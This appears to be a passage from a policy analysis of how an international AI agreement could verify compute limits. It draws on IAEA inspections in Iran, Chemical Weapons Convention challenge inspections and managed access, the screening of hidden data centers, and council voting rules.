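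Amano had good reason to be careful, because if a speech were enough to trigger an inspection, any government could use inspectors to embarrass a rival. But inspectors did not reach Turquzabad until the following February. They found uranium particles there, which supported the tip that nuclear material had been present but could not confirm Netanyahu's claim that Iran had removed 15 kg of radioactive material.

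In his speech, Netanyahu also revealed to Iran exactly which building Israel was watching. Containers had started leaving the building that summer, before the speech, and Netanyahu attributed their removal to the archive raid. A government that reveals its evidence to persuade other countries also warns the host, and a host needs only a day or so of warning to remove chips.

### What could support a request about compute

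A request about a suspected data center could draw on satellite images, electricity data, gaps in chip records and whistleblowers. Governments would add their own satellites, intercepted communications and other remote sensing, which arms control treaties call national technical means. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements in July 2026. Six included satellite surveillance, five included power-use monitoring, and five included whistleblower protection.

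They divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips out of unmonitored buildings, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Smaller unknown buildings are much harder to find, but a known chip is about as hard to monitor in a small building as in a large one.

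They estimate that satellites can find most data centers that draw more than about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is the large cooling equipment. As data centers get smaller than that, their equipment looks more like that of ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What satellites can distinguish | Data centers worldwide above this power |
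|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually enough, if nobody is hiding the site | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The 10 MW count is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the 1 MW range themselves from the other two rows.

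The 10 MW limit rests on only one test of a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed four below it, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites were tested. If 20 of them were above 10 MW, a program that misses one in ten such sites on average would still find all 20 about 12 percent of the time. They acknowledge that the limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

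The test also provides little information about a site that someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The example site is at the bottom of that range. An intelligence service might find it, but an agreement could not depend on its doing so.

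Newer chips will make the power limit less useful because they need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing, or about 1,190 watts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 437 watts each. A hall with the example site's 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need 4.4 MW, or less than 7 MW with generous overhead, which is well below the size at which the satellite test worked.

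Electricity records could help confirm a suspicion, since a data center draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. A utility would notice a 10 MW load, but its other large customers would include smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals. The inspecting side would also need the utility's cooperation, and a state utility is unlikely to help a foreign government investigate a military base. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they are better for checking a named site than for searching a country.

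A whistleblower could supply the address that chip records lack. But a small site has few employees, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers and the host can more easily work out who talked. The disclosure problem would therefore be worst at small sites, where satellites are also least able to replace a human source.

Public researchers face similar limits even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI says some data centers are too obscure for it to find, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI also had regulatory filings for the Omaha site, but it still marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the user as speculative.

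### Fifty-one flags for one violator

Suppose the inspecting agency screens 1,000 candidate buildings, one of which hides a violation. Its test catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent buildings. These rates are invented, and they are probably generous for a site that someone is hiding. The expected number of flags is:

1 × 0.95 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51

At most one of the 51 flagged buildings is the violator, so each has about a 1.9 percent chance of being the right one. The test is rarely wrong about any particular building, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms across 999 innocent ones.

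Suppose the agreement allows 20 visits a year, since arms control treaties often cap inspections. Visiting all 51 buildings would take about two and a half years. If the agency picked 20 at random, it would have a 37 percent chance of reaching the violator in the first year, and at least 19 of the visits would be to innocent buildings.

A second source changes this dramatically if it is independent of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates and the agency applies it to the 51 flagged buildings. It would clear all but two or three of the innocent ones:

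0.95 × 0.95 + 999 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 3.4

Each remaining building has a 27 percent chance of being the violator, and the agency can visit all of them and still have most of its annual allowance left. However, the agency is slightly more likely to miss the violator, because both tests have to flag it.

| Screening method | Buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is the violator | Chance of reaching the violator within 20 visits |
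|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 51 | 1.9% | 37% |
| Two independent tests | 3.4 | 27% | 90% |
| Two tests, with the second repeating half of the first one's false alarms | 26 | 3.5% | 70% |
| Two independent tests, each catching only half of hidden sites | 2.7 | 9% | 25% |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the second. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, and they are separate measurements, but one innocent building can look suspicious in both. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has heavy cooling equipment and draws power around the clock. The agency faced a similar problem with Iran, when it had to judge whether reports from many governments really came from many sources.

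Assuming 1,000 candidates is reasonable for buildings of about 10 MW, since that is within estimates of how many data centers of that size exist worldwide, though a single country would have fewer. At 1 MW, there could be as many as 30,000 worldwide. A single test would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them. Requiring two independent tests to flag a site would still leave 75 wrongly flagged, and visiting them all would take nearly four years.

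The calculation also assumes that somebody is cheating. If nobody is, one test still flags about 50 buildings, and every visit needlessly exposes a military or commercial site to foreigners. A reliable chip register would help the agency judge these flags. If almost all chips are accounted for, a flag is more likely to be a false alarm, and if 10,000 are missing, the agency has a better reason to use its visits.

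Whistleblowers also help because they can name one building, so the agency does not have to choose among a thousand. Suppose one such tip in four is true. If the agency then runs the same satellite test on the named building, a positive result raises the chance of a violation from 25 to 86 percent. Satellite images are much more useful for checking a tip than for searching a country.

### What commercial images could change

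Commercial images ease part of the disclosure problem because a government can show them to everyone without helping the host identify a spy. Other countries can also buy their own images from another company. Outside groups already use satellites to track large AI data centers, as in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some companies also sell thermal images, which could show whether a hall is running. According to DataCentreNews UK, one of these companies, SatVu, claims that it can take images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

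Satellite images should help more with suspected data centers than they did with Iran. At Parchin, the images could show only the outside of the building, but the suspected explosive tests would have taken place years earlier inside a closed chamber. A working data center gives off heat continuously, and the equipment that removes it is usually outside, where a satellite might see it.

But the image would show cooling equipment, not AI chips. The host could say that the hall contains a weather computer or a weapons simulator. That would be plausible on a military base, and no outside picture could disprove it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still require the host to declare any AI chips there, so the dispute would be about which chips are inside. To settle that from a distance, the accusing government would probably need a human source, an intercepted message or a supplier's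 records, and only the supplier's records would be easy to show.

In the whistleblower example, the agency might privately put the chance of a violation at 86 percent. If it can show other governments only the satellite image, that evidence supports a chance of only about 2 percent, as in the first row of the table. They would have to trust the agency about the rest of the evidence, much as they did with the documents of 2005.

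## Sovereignty claims and refusals at military sites

A government may refuse to let foreigners onto a military base even when the evidence for an inspection is good. Iranian officials have given four reasons: the IAEA has no legal right to enter the site, the site is military and its work is conventional, inspectors' findings will reach hostile states, and one concession will lead to unlimited demands. They have often made these arguments together, but each depends on different facts, and some would be much stronger than others at a data center.

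### The legal right to enter

A state has only the treaty obligations it accepts, and Iran never ratified the Additional Protocol. In its 2012 note, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA counted 61 countries that were not implementing the protocol and argued that nobody could turn a voluntary instrument into a legal duty. Iran had earlier applied the protocol to build confidence, for more than two and a half years according to the mission but about 26 months by the agency's dates. In a later note (IAEA, *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission*, 2013), the mission added that the agency's director general had no mandate to define a sovereign state's obligations unilaterally.

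Iran had a good argument against the visit to Parchin that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requested in 2012, because it was not applying the Additional Protocol then. The basic safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material, which the IAEA interprets as requiring it to look for undeclared material too. Iran replied that the same clause allows safeguards only "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Those terms include special inspections, which can reach undeclared places. But the IAEA asked for a "transparency visit", according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, a skeptical analysis that the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI published during the dispute. Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to grant such a visit. The UN Security Council had also told Iran to take the steps the IAEA's board required, but Iran considered the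 council's resolutions illegal.

The argument was much weaker in 2020, when Iran refused access to Marivan and Varamin while it was applying the protocol. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, set out Iran's legal case that June in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). He argued that the protocol requires the agency to give its reasons and let the state clarify any question first. He said the clarification had to cover the legality and authenticity of the evidence, which in his view came from Israeli espionage. He also argued that the agency could ask Iran to clarify only what Iran had reported, and that Iran had submitted no report that raised these questions. He concluded that nobody should call Iran's response a "denial", because the request had no legal basis.

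Governments do not file reports on sites they are hiding, so Kamalvandi's reading would protect the places the protocol was written to reach. The agency had also given Iran an opportunity to clarify by sending questions about both sites five months before asking to enter. His demand to examine the evidence is more reasonable, but it raises the disclosure problem again.

An AI agreement could avoid much of this argument by putting the right to inspect in the main treaty. Iran twice started and then stopped applying the protocol. When it stopped the second time, in February 2021, its atomic energy organization said that access under the protocol and the JCPOA would end and only its safeguards commitments would continue, according to IRNA's *Iran's AEO explanation on joint statement with IAEA* (2021). In 2026 its foreign ministry was still treating the protocol as something to trade for sanctions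 relief, as Iran Daily's *Additional Protocol adoption tied to sanctions relief in potential US deal* reported. If a host can suspend challenge inspections without leaving the treaty, it will probably do so when relations are worst, which is when its rivals most want to inspect.

### Military sites and conventional work

On 20 May 2015, two months before Iran signed the JCPOA, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei ruled out inspections of "any of the military sites", according to a news summary by Harvard's Belfer Center. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, later called Parchin a conventional military site where construction was normal and "not the agency's concern". Daoud reports in *Iranian Atomic Envoy* that the Iranian news agency Tasnim supported this by quoting John Kerry, then US secretary of state, who had also described Parchin as conventional and said new construction there would face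 no IAEA restrictions.

This objection is strongest when it concerns the work at a site rather than the land, because every army tests explosives and the IAEA's job is to account for nuclear material. Parchin is an explosives complex of about 40 square kilometers, with hundreds of buildings. SIPRI argued that a steel chamber like the one the agency described was too large for small tests of a bomb's neutron source and too small for a full-scale explosion, and that a country developing its first bomb could test in the open or in a tunnel. It concluded that the agency was "stretching its mandate to the limit" on weak evidence. Even a weapons test would arguably have been outside the basic safeguards agreement if it used no uranium.

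The agreements do not exempt military land, however. The basic agreement has an exception for nuclear material in military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, but a state must arrange it with the agency, and it covers the material, not a place. The Additional Protocol lets the agency request access to any location to take environmental samples. If the state cannot provide that access, it must try without delay to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means. Kamalvandi argued in 2015 that the protocol contained no specific obligation to open military sites, according to Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA to Access Non-Nuclear Sites within Framework of Additional Protocol* (2015). The protocol does not mention military sites, but Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, pointed out that a right of access to any place implicitly includes them, although the agency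 needs precisely defined grounds to use it.

Director General Amano said that the agency asked to visit military sites in many countries from time to time. "So why not Iran?"

Iran's practice was also more flexible than its statements. It had already admitted inspectors to defense sites at Kolahdouz, Lavisan-Shian and Parchin. In January 2005 the agency named four areas of interest at Parchin, and Iran let it choose one area and enter five buildings. The following month Iran said there was "no justification for any additional visit", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant the IAEA Further Access to Parchin* (2005). It then allowed another visit in November. Although Iran was applying the protocol throughout 2005, the agency's report described the January visit as a voluntary transparency measure. Amano entered the disputed building at Parchin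 four months after Khamenei's statement. Two years later Ali Shamkhani, the head of Iran's national security council, again called access to military sites a "closed case", as Majidyar reported in *Top Iranian Official* (2017).

This objection is legally weaker for AI, since military use is no defense under a rule against undeclared chips, but it is stronger in practice because military and civilian computing can share a hall, and even a server. The same chips could simulate a missile and later train a language model, so an inspector who came to count them might be close to military secrets. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Negotiators could go further and require every large cluster on a base to have its own building, which inspectors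 could reach without passing through anything else.

### Findings that reach hostile states

Iran's third complaint was that the IAEA failed to protect confidential information about its program. In the 2012 note, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA said the director general had broken a confidentiality clause in the agency's statute and another in Iran's safeguards agreement by reporting details such as the number of centrifuges installed and the amount of material fed into them. Outside analysts published the reports almost immediately, with their own calculations.

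Iran also objected to interviews with its scientists, which Khamenei called interrogation. Iran had reason to worry, because assassins had killed several people connected with the nuclear program between 2010 and 2012, and a list of names and workplaces could help someone plan another attack. Kamalvandi quoted a Russian representative's warning that intelligence services might use the agency to check what their own spies had told them. They could do this even if the inspectors behaved perfectly, by comparing a source's claims with the agency's published findings.

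The confidentiality clauses partly support this complaint. The agency must protect what it learns, but it must also tell its board enough to judge whether Iran is complying, including the number of centrifuges. Publishing details that the board does not need is harder to justify, and the rules do not prevent a board member's government from using what it reads for military planning.

Inspections can also be used for spying. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the government that requests a challenge inspection send an observer. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a British practice inspection in which the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts responded by confining him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

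This objection is stronger for AI than it was for Iran. An inspector who visits an enrichment plant may learn something about its design but cannot leave with the enriched uranium. A trained model, however, can fit on a portable drive, and algorithms are even easier to carry. A method that halves the cost of training might fit on a page, and an inspector chosen for their technical expertise could memorize it.

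Companies were already poorly protected against this kind of theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that none met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and untrustworthy insiders. The top level is meant to stop attacks by leading states. Security may have improved since then, but a host that doubts its own defenses has a genuine reason to keep a rival's experts out of the data hall.

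The number of chips on a base may itself be a military secret, and no inspection could verify it without revealing it. Inspectors could still limit what they report, for example by stating only that the hall exceeded its declared total and leaving out the floor plan, equipment makers and staff names. The host would have to let its rivals learn this much or stay out of the agreement.

### One concession and then another

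Khamenei told military cadets in 2015 that Iran had to resist "excessive demands" (Ghazi, *Iran rules out nuclear inspections of military sites*, 2015). According to a news video on Dailymotion (2015), he reasoned that the more lenient Iran was, the more the United States and its allies would demand.

Iran had some evidence for its complaint that the inquiry kept expanding. In 2007 it agreed a work plan with the International Atomic Energy Agency that listed six outstanding issues and stated that no others remained. Iran says it resolved all six by 2008. The agency kept pressing it about documents on weapons work, which the plan had treated separately. The plan asked Iran only for a written assessment of these documents, which Iran supplied. By 2011 the agency was asking about "possible military dimensions", a heading that does not appear in the plan. It also asked to return to Parchin, a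 military site it had already visited twice. Iran's mission called this a "seemingly endless process" and said a military site could not be opened repeatedly. It wanted the agency to combine all the related issues, make one more visit and close the file.

The agency refused to promise that because, according to SIPRI, it thought the issues were connected and that new evidence might require new questions. Later events support the agency's position. The board closed the question of past weapons work in December 2015, but the archive that Israel took in 2018 contained information about places the agency had not known about. If closing the question had prevented further visits, inspectors could not have gone to Varamin, where they found uranium.

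Limiting the number or length of visits would address Iran's complaint better than promising to close the file. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. An AI agreement could also cap the number of visits per year. A host would then know the maximum it could be asked to accept, and inspectors could still return to a site if they learned something new.

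The fear of endless demands should also be weaker between the United States and China, because each could inspect the other. Iran could not send inspectors to an American base, however many visits it allowed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept the inspections it requires of Iran, and Israel has not joined the treaty. According to the Middle East Institute, Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to Khamenei, rejected the agency's claim to treat civilian and military sites alike as an "invention" and said that if Amano were independent, he would insist on visiting Israel's nuclear sites.

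If China could answer a weak inspection request with one of its own, Washington would have a reason to make only requests it considered important. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that this restraint can go too far. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect, so Iran's prediction of unlimited demands was wrong for that treaty. Tucker notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested a challenge inspection, and lists fear of a retaliatory inspection among the considerations that could affect such a request.

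Reciprocity would also protect the two sides unevenly. If most of one side's chips are in commercial data centers and most of the other's are on military land, the same number of visits will expose different secrets. Smaller countries would have even less protection. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council approves inspections, and a government without a seat on it could end up in much the same position as Iran.

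### The American power to refuse

The United States has also reserved the right to refuse inspectors on security grounds. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in October 1998, it included a "National security exception" (govinfo, *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). This section lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

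That is a low standard, since the President need only find that a threat is possible. The section begins with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but it provides no test for consistency with that objective and does not require anyone to review the decision. It applies to both routine and challenge inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host take measures to protect national security during an inspection, but the host must still provide access within the requested perimeter and may not use those measures to conceal a violation. If it provides less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. The American law allows a President to refuse the whole inspection, which the treaty does not permit.

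Another provision lets the President reject an individual inspector who would pose a risk to national security or "economic well-being", and courts cannot review the decision (govinfo). In AI inspections, the President could cite economic well-being to reject almost any competent engineer from a rival country.

The same law requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner withholds consent. The government must show a judge probable cause that a violation has occurred or is occurring, using whatever evidence the requesting country has supplied. The treaty allows for this by recognizing constitutional limits on searches. The rule would matter a good deal for AI inspections because many American AI data centers are privately owned. A satellite image that indicates a 2 percent chance of a violation would probably not persuade a judge. A whistleblower's tip might,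 but the requesting government would have to let an American court see it.

The American and Iranian records differ. Congress gave the President the power to refuse a challenge inspection, and no President has needed to use it, whereas Iran kept inspectors out of named buildings for months or years. But the American law shows that governments with very different relations to inspectors want to make the final decision about their own military sites. If every party to an AI agreement passed a similar exception, the 24-hour deadline in the draft treaty would apply only to hosts that chose to meet it.

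### How managed access works

The usual compromise is managed access, which means entry under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Iranian officials disagreed about it. In May 2015 Abbas Araghchi, one of Iran's nuclear negotiators, said Iran would accept "managed inspections" under the Additional Protocol but not interviews with its scientists, according to Al-Monitor (2015). Within weeks Massoud Jazayeri, the deputy chief of staff of the armed forces, said any inspection of a military site was unacceptable, "including managed and restricted access", according to the Belfer Center.

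The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for managed access. Once inspectors are at the perimeter, the process is:

1. The host briefs the team on safety and gives it a map of the site. It can identify equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The team writes an inspection plan that names the places it wants to enter. It must consider changes the host suggests.
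3. The two sides negotiate how far inspectors may go into each place and what they may do there, including whether they may take samples. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, within its constitutional limits.
4. The host protects its secrets. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing all of them.
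5. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway.

Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods that will work. They may record only facts related to the suspicion, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

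According to Tucker, British officials tested these methods at their own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. This is encouraging, but the exercises were much easier than a real inspection would be. The hosts had an interest in showing that the system worked, and trial inspections generally used teams of about ten people. Much also depended on the host's manner. Inspectors became suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful, and some of the worst briefings in such exercises were at American military sites, where officials tended to say as little as possible.

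### Managed access at the example site

At the example site, the host could hide most of what it wants to keep secret and still let inspectors count the chips. Inspectors need to see the hardware, but they do not need to read a screen, open a file or know who works there.

| Part of the site | What the host could cover or withhold | What inspectors would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Racks and servers | Project names and other labels | A view of every rack, and the inside of any server they choose |
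| AI chips | What the chips are computing | Model, serial number and a test that each sampled chip works |
| Screens and control desks | Everything | Nothing |
| Data storage | All files, including model weights | Proof that the cabinets contain no AI chips |
| Network | Addresses and destinations | The number of fast connections between servers |
| Power and cooling | The layout of the rest of the base's supply | Total power to the hall, and a look at the cooling plant |
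| Neighboring rooms | Most of the contents | Enough of a view to rule out more racks |

The convention's limit on chemical analysis could be a useful model for the chip test. A device could report only whether listed AI chips were present and how many, without copying the server's data. Attestation comes close to this. The host could first disconnect the storage and the network, then record everything that passed between the device and the server. The host would still worry that a foreign device might plant software, and inspectors would worry that a device supplied by the host might give false readings. Both sides would probably have to examine the device beforehand and leave it at the site afterwards.

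Opening one full rack of H100 servers would be enough to prove a violation, but an innocent host would find it much harder to clear itself. Suppose the host says that all 313 racks contain ordinary servers and lets inspectors open 30 chosen at random. If a tenth of the racks hold AI servers, the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one rack does, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Random selection would therefore be likely to detect a hall full of AI chips, but could easily miss a few illegal servers among many legal ones.

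A full count could take longer than the visit. According to Tucker, inspectors at a chemical site would each spend about eight hours a day on active inspection, which gives 28 hours over the 84-hour limit. If ten pairs of inspectors each checked a server every 15 minutes, they would check:

10 pairs × 28 hours × 4 servers an hour = 1,120 servers

That is 130 fewer than the example site contains, and a host that argued over every cover would quickly reduce the number further. Counting racks and sampling servers at random would be more realistic.

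Some limits on access would defeat the purpose of an inspection. A covered rack could contain ten-year-old office servers or the newest AI chips. The convention lets the host decide whether to lift part of a cover, so the host could reveal only ordinary equipment. Looking from the doorway would not help much, because racks of different servers look alike from a distance. If the host switched everything off, inspectors could read serial numbers but could not tell working chips from replicas. If the host chose which servers to open, the sample would prove nothing about the others. An AI agreement would therefore need to say that a host may cover screens, labels and storage but not the boards that hold the chips, and that inspectors choose which servers to open.

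Managed access would help much less if the rule restricted training runs instead of chips. Inspectors would then need evidence such as the model and the logs, which are also what the host most wants to protect, so the host could not hide its secrets without hiding the evidence.

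## Who can order an inspection and what follows a refusal

Managed access applies only after somebody has authorized a visit. The nuclear system, the chemical weapons treaty and the draft AI treaty give the power to authorize one to different people. This difference matters most when the host is a powerful country that does not want inspectors.

### Three ways to authorize a visit

The IAEA's director general can ask for a special inspection on his own authority. If the state objects, the agency's 35-member board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it. The board can decide by vote, and no member has a veto. Finding a secret nuclear plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards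 department. The director general therefore depends on governments for tips.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. The council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and the accusing and accused countries can't vote. When both sit on the council, nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection go ahead by abstaining or supporting it. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs.

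The draft by Scher and colleagues reverses this default. A party can request an inspection, and analysts at the draft's technical body can prompt one, but every member of an Executive Council must agree before it goes ahead. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit more. It can approve at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory, unless it agrees by consensus to change the limit. The inspected country must also accept the inspectors, so a host without a council seat can still obstruct the visit.

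| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The director general | Any member | Any party, or the technical body's analysts |
| Who decides | The board, by vote, if the state objects | Nobody has to approve; three-quarters of the council can stop it | Every member of the council |
| Can the host block the decision alone? | No | No | Yes, if it sits on the council |
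| Limit on visits | None | None | 20 a year in each party's territory |
| If the host shuts the gate | The board can find non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council | The council reviews the case and can recommend measures to the full membership | The council can impose or call for penalties, again by consensus |

### When the host sits on the council

If the example site were in China and the United States asked to inspect it, or the other way round, the host could block the inspection because the draft does not exclude the accused country from voting. The 24-hour deadline for access would then never start. A third country would have no vote, but either the United States or China could block an inspection there. The draft would therefore work best against countries that neither of them protects, and it would be least effective against the two countries that do most of the advanced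 AI development.

The host could also block the consequences. The council decides whether a party has violated the agreement, and it can then require extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the host could not veto another party's "protective actions". The draft lets a party take these actions, including military attack, as a last resort against anyone it has credible evidence is breaking the main rules. The council reviews these actions but need not approve them first. On paper, the United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect the example site but not to attack it. This is odd, because an inspection is the obvious way to find out whether an attack is justified.

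The best reason to accept the veto is that doing so probably gives up little. A council vote would not get American inspectors onto a Chinese base, or the reverse, if the host government had decided to keep them out. Neither government would be likely to sign a treaty that required it to obey such a vote, and there would be no agreement without both of them. Scher and colleagues say that their voting rules reflect who holds power over AI and that a small council can act faster.

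The draft is also meant to make inspections less necessary. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments for their own verification. Parties would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. The draft would also void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, ban retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and require parties to offer them asylum. Nuclear safeguards offer informants no such protection. However, an engineer on a military base would still have to get out of the country before asylum could help much.

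The veto has a drawback, however. Under the draft, a council member can vote against an inspection without breaking any rule, whereas a government that refuses a chemical weapons inspection breaks the treaty, and every other member can see this.

The chemical weapons rule bars the accuser and the accused from voting, so it would not work for a council with only those two members. A larger council could use that rule or require a majority in favor. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection.

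With two members, the simplest change would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both agreed to stop it. The accuser would never agree, so each side could demand visits up to an annual limit. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, worked much like this for declared bases and gave each side 18 visits a year. An AI agreement with more members would need to divide its allowance among the countries that request visits. Otherwise an ally of the host could use up the whole allowance on pointless inspections.

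The draft lets the head of the technical body change the FLOP limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the council's approval. Negotiators could also let that official order urgent inspections in the same way, which might get a team inside the example site before the council voted. The United States and China would have to appoint the official jointly, and neither could dismiss them alone. That would make the official more independent, but it might also make both governments reluctant to grant the power.

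### Powers that governments rarely use

Governments have rarely used the strongest inspection powers they already have. Heinonen counted only two attempts at a special inspection. One was in Romania in 1992, to check unreported plutonium separation experiments under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989. The request came in May, and the IAEA's director general reported the results in September. The new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, so the visit barely tested what happens when a host objects.

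In January 1992, before either of Heinonen's cases, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported about half a dozen special inspections in the previous 20 years. The newspaper may have included extra visits to declared plants, some of which the safeguards agreements also call special inspections. Either count is tiny compared with the thousands of routine inspections the agency carried out over those decades.

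In the other case, North Korea refused access to suspect sites, and the director general invoked the special inspection procedure in February 1993. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, North Korea refused again and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the council called on North Korea to comply.

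North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but allowed inspectors to do only limited work, such as maintaining their surveillance equipment. According to the IAEA's own account, the director general told the board in December that this work no longer gave any meaningful assurance, even about declared plants. The Security Council repeated its call the following March. In the 40 days between the board's referral and the council's first call, the example site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 14 times the draft treaty's ceiling.

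The chemical weapons procedure needs much less support from other governments, yet no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article for Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great-power patron. Even if the patron cannot block the visit, it can presumably retaliate against the accuser in trade or in some other dispute.

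They drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties but give no figures for this claim, which is plausible but probably incomplete. An accuser also risks exposing its source, inviting a retaliatory inspection or looking foolish if inspectors find nothing. Some governments may have settled their doubts in private talks, which the convention encourages them to try first.

### Automatic triggers

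Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies detected by a global monitoring network should automatically trigger challenge inspections, without the need for an accuser. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that operators share voluntarily. They found that treaties with institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaties in which states inspect each other, so an international body would be a natural choice to run the network.

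The proposal's main weakness is false alarms. It does not discuss them, though it acknowledges that someone would have to calibrate the triggers. Checking the 50 or so false alarms in the earlier screening example would take more than twice the draft's 20 visits. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more hidden data centers.

The host would also control much of the data. It would not report readings from a hall it was hiding on a military base, and if it knew the trigger's threshold, it could keep the hall's power use just below that level. It could also set off the trigger at harmless buildings to use up the annual allowance of inspections.

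A more modest version might work better. An alarm could require the technical body to ask the host for an explanation, and an inspection would follow only if the answer was inadequate. Governments still wouldn't have to make the accusation, and an innocent host could explain a new factory or a cryptocurrency mine before inspectors travelled. But someone would have to judge the answers, and if the council did so by consensus, a host with a seat could again veto an inspection.

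### What refusal cost Iran

The IAEA's board can suspend technical assistance to a state and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership privileges. But according to UNIDIR, the agency's key means of enforcement is reporting the state to the UN Security Council. The agency's statute says the board "shall" report non-compliance, while the model safeguards agreement says it "may", and in practice the board decides whether to report.

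The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. It was concerned about access to buildings, but also about years of undeclared nuclear work and Iran's return to enrichment research. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month, so inspectors lost their right to complementary access. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added more over the next four years, mainly because Iran would not suspend enrichment. The Council lifted most of the sanctions after the JCPOA.

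It is hard to work out what consequences Iran faced for refusing access to any one building. Iran kept International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors out of the main building at Parchin for three and a half years, but most of the sanctions it was under had started before the agency asked to go in.

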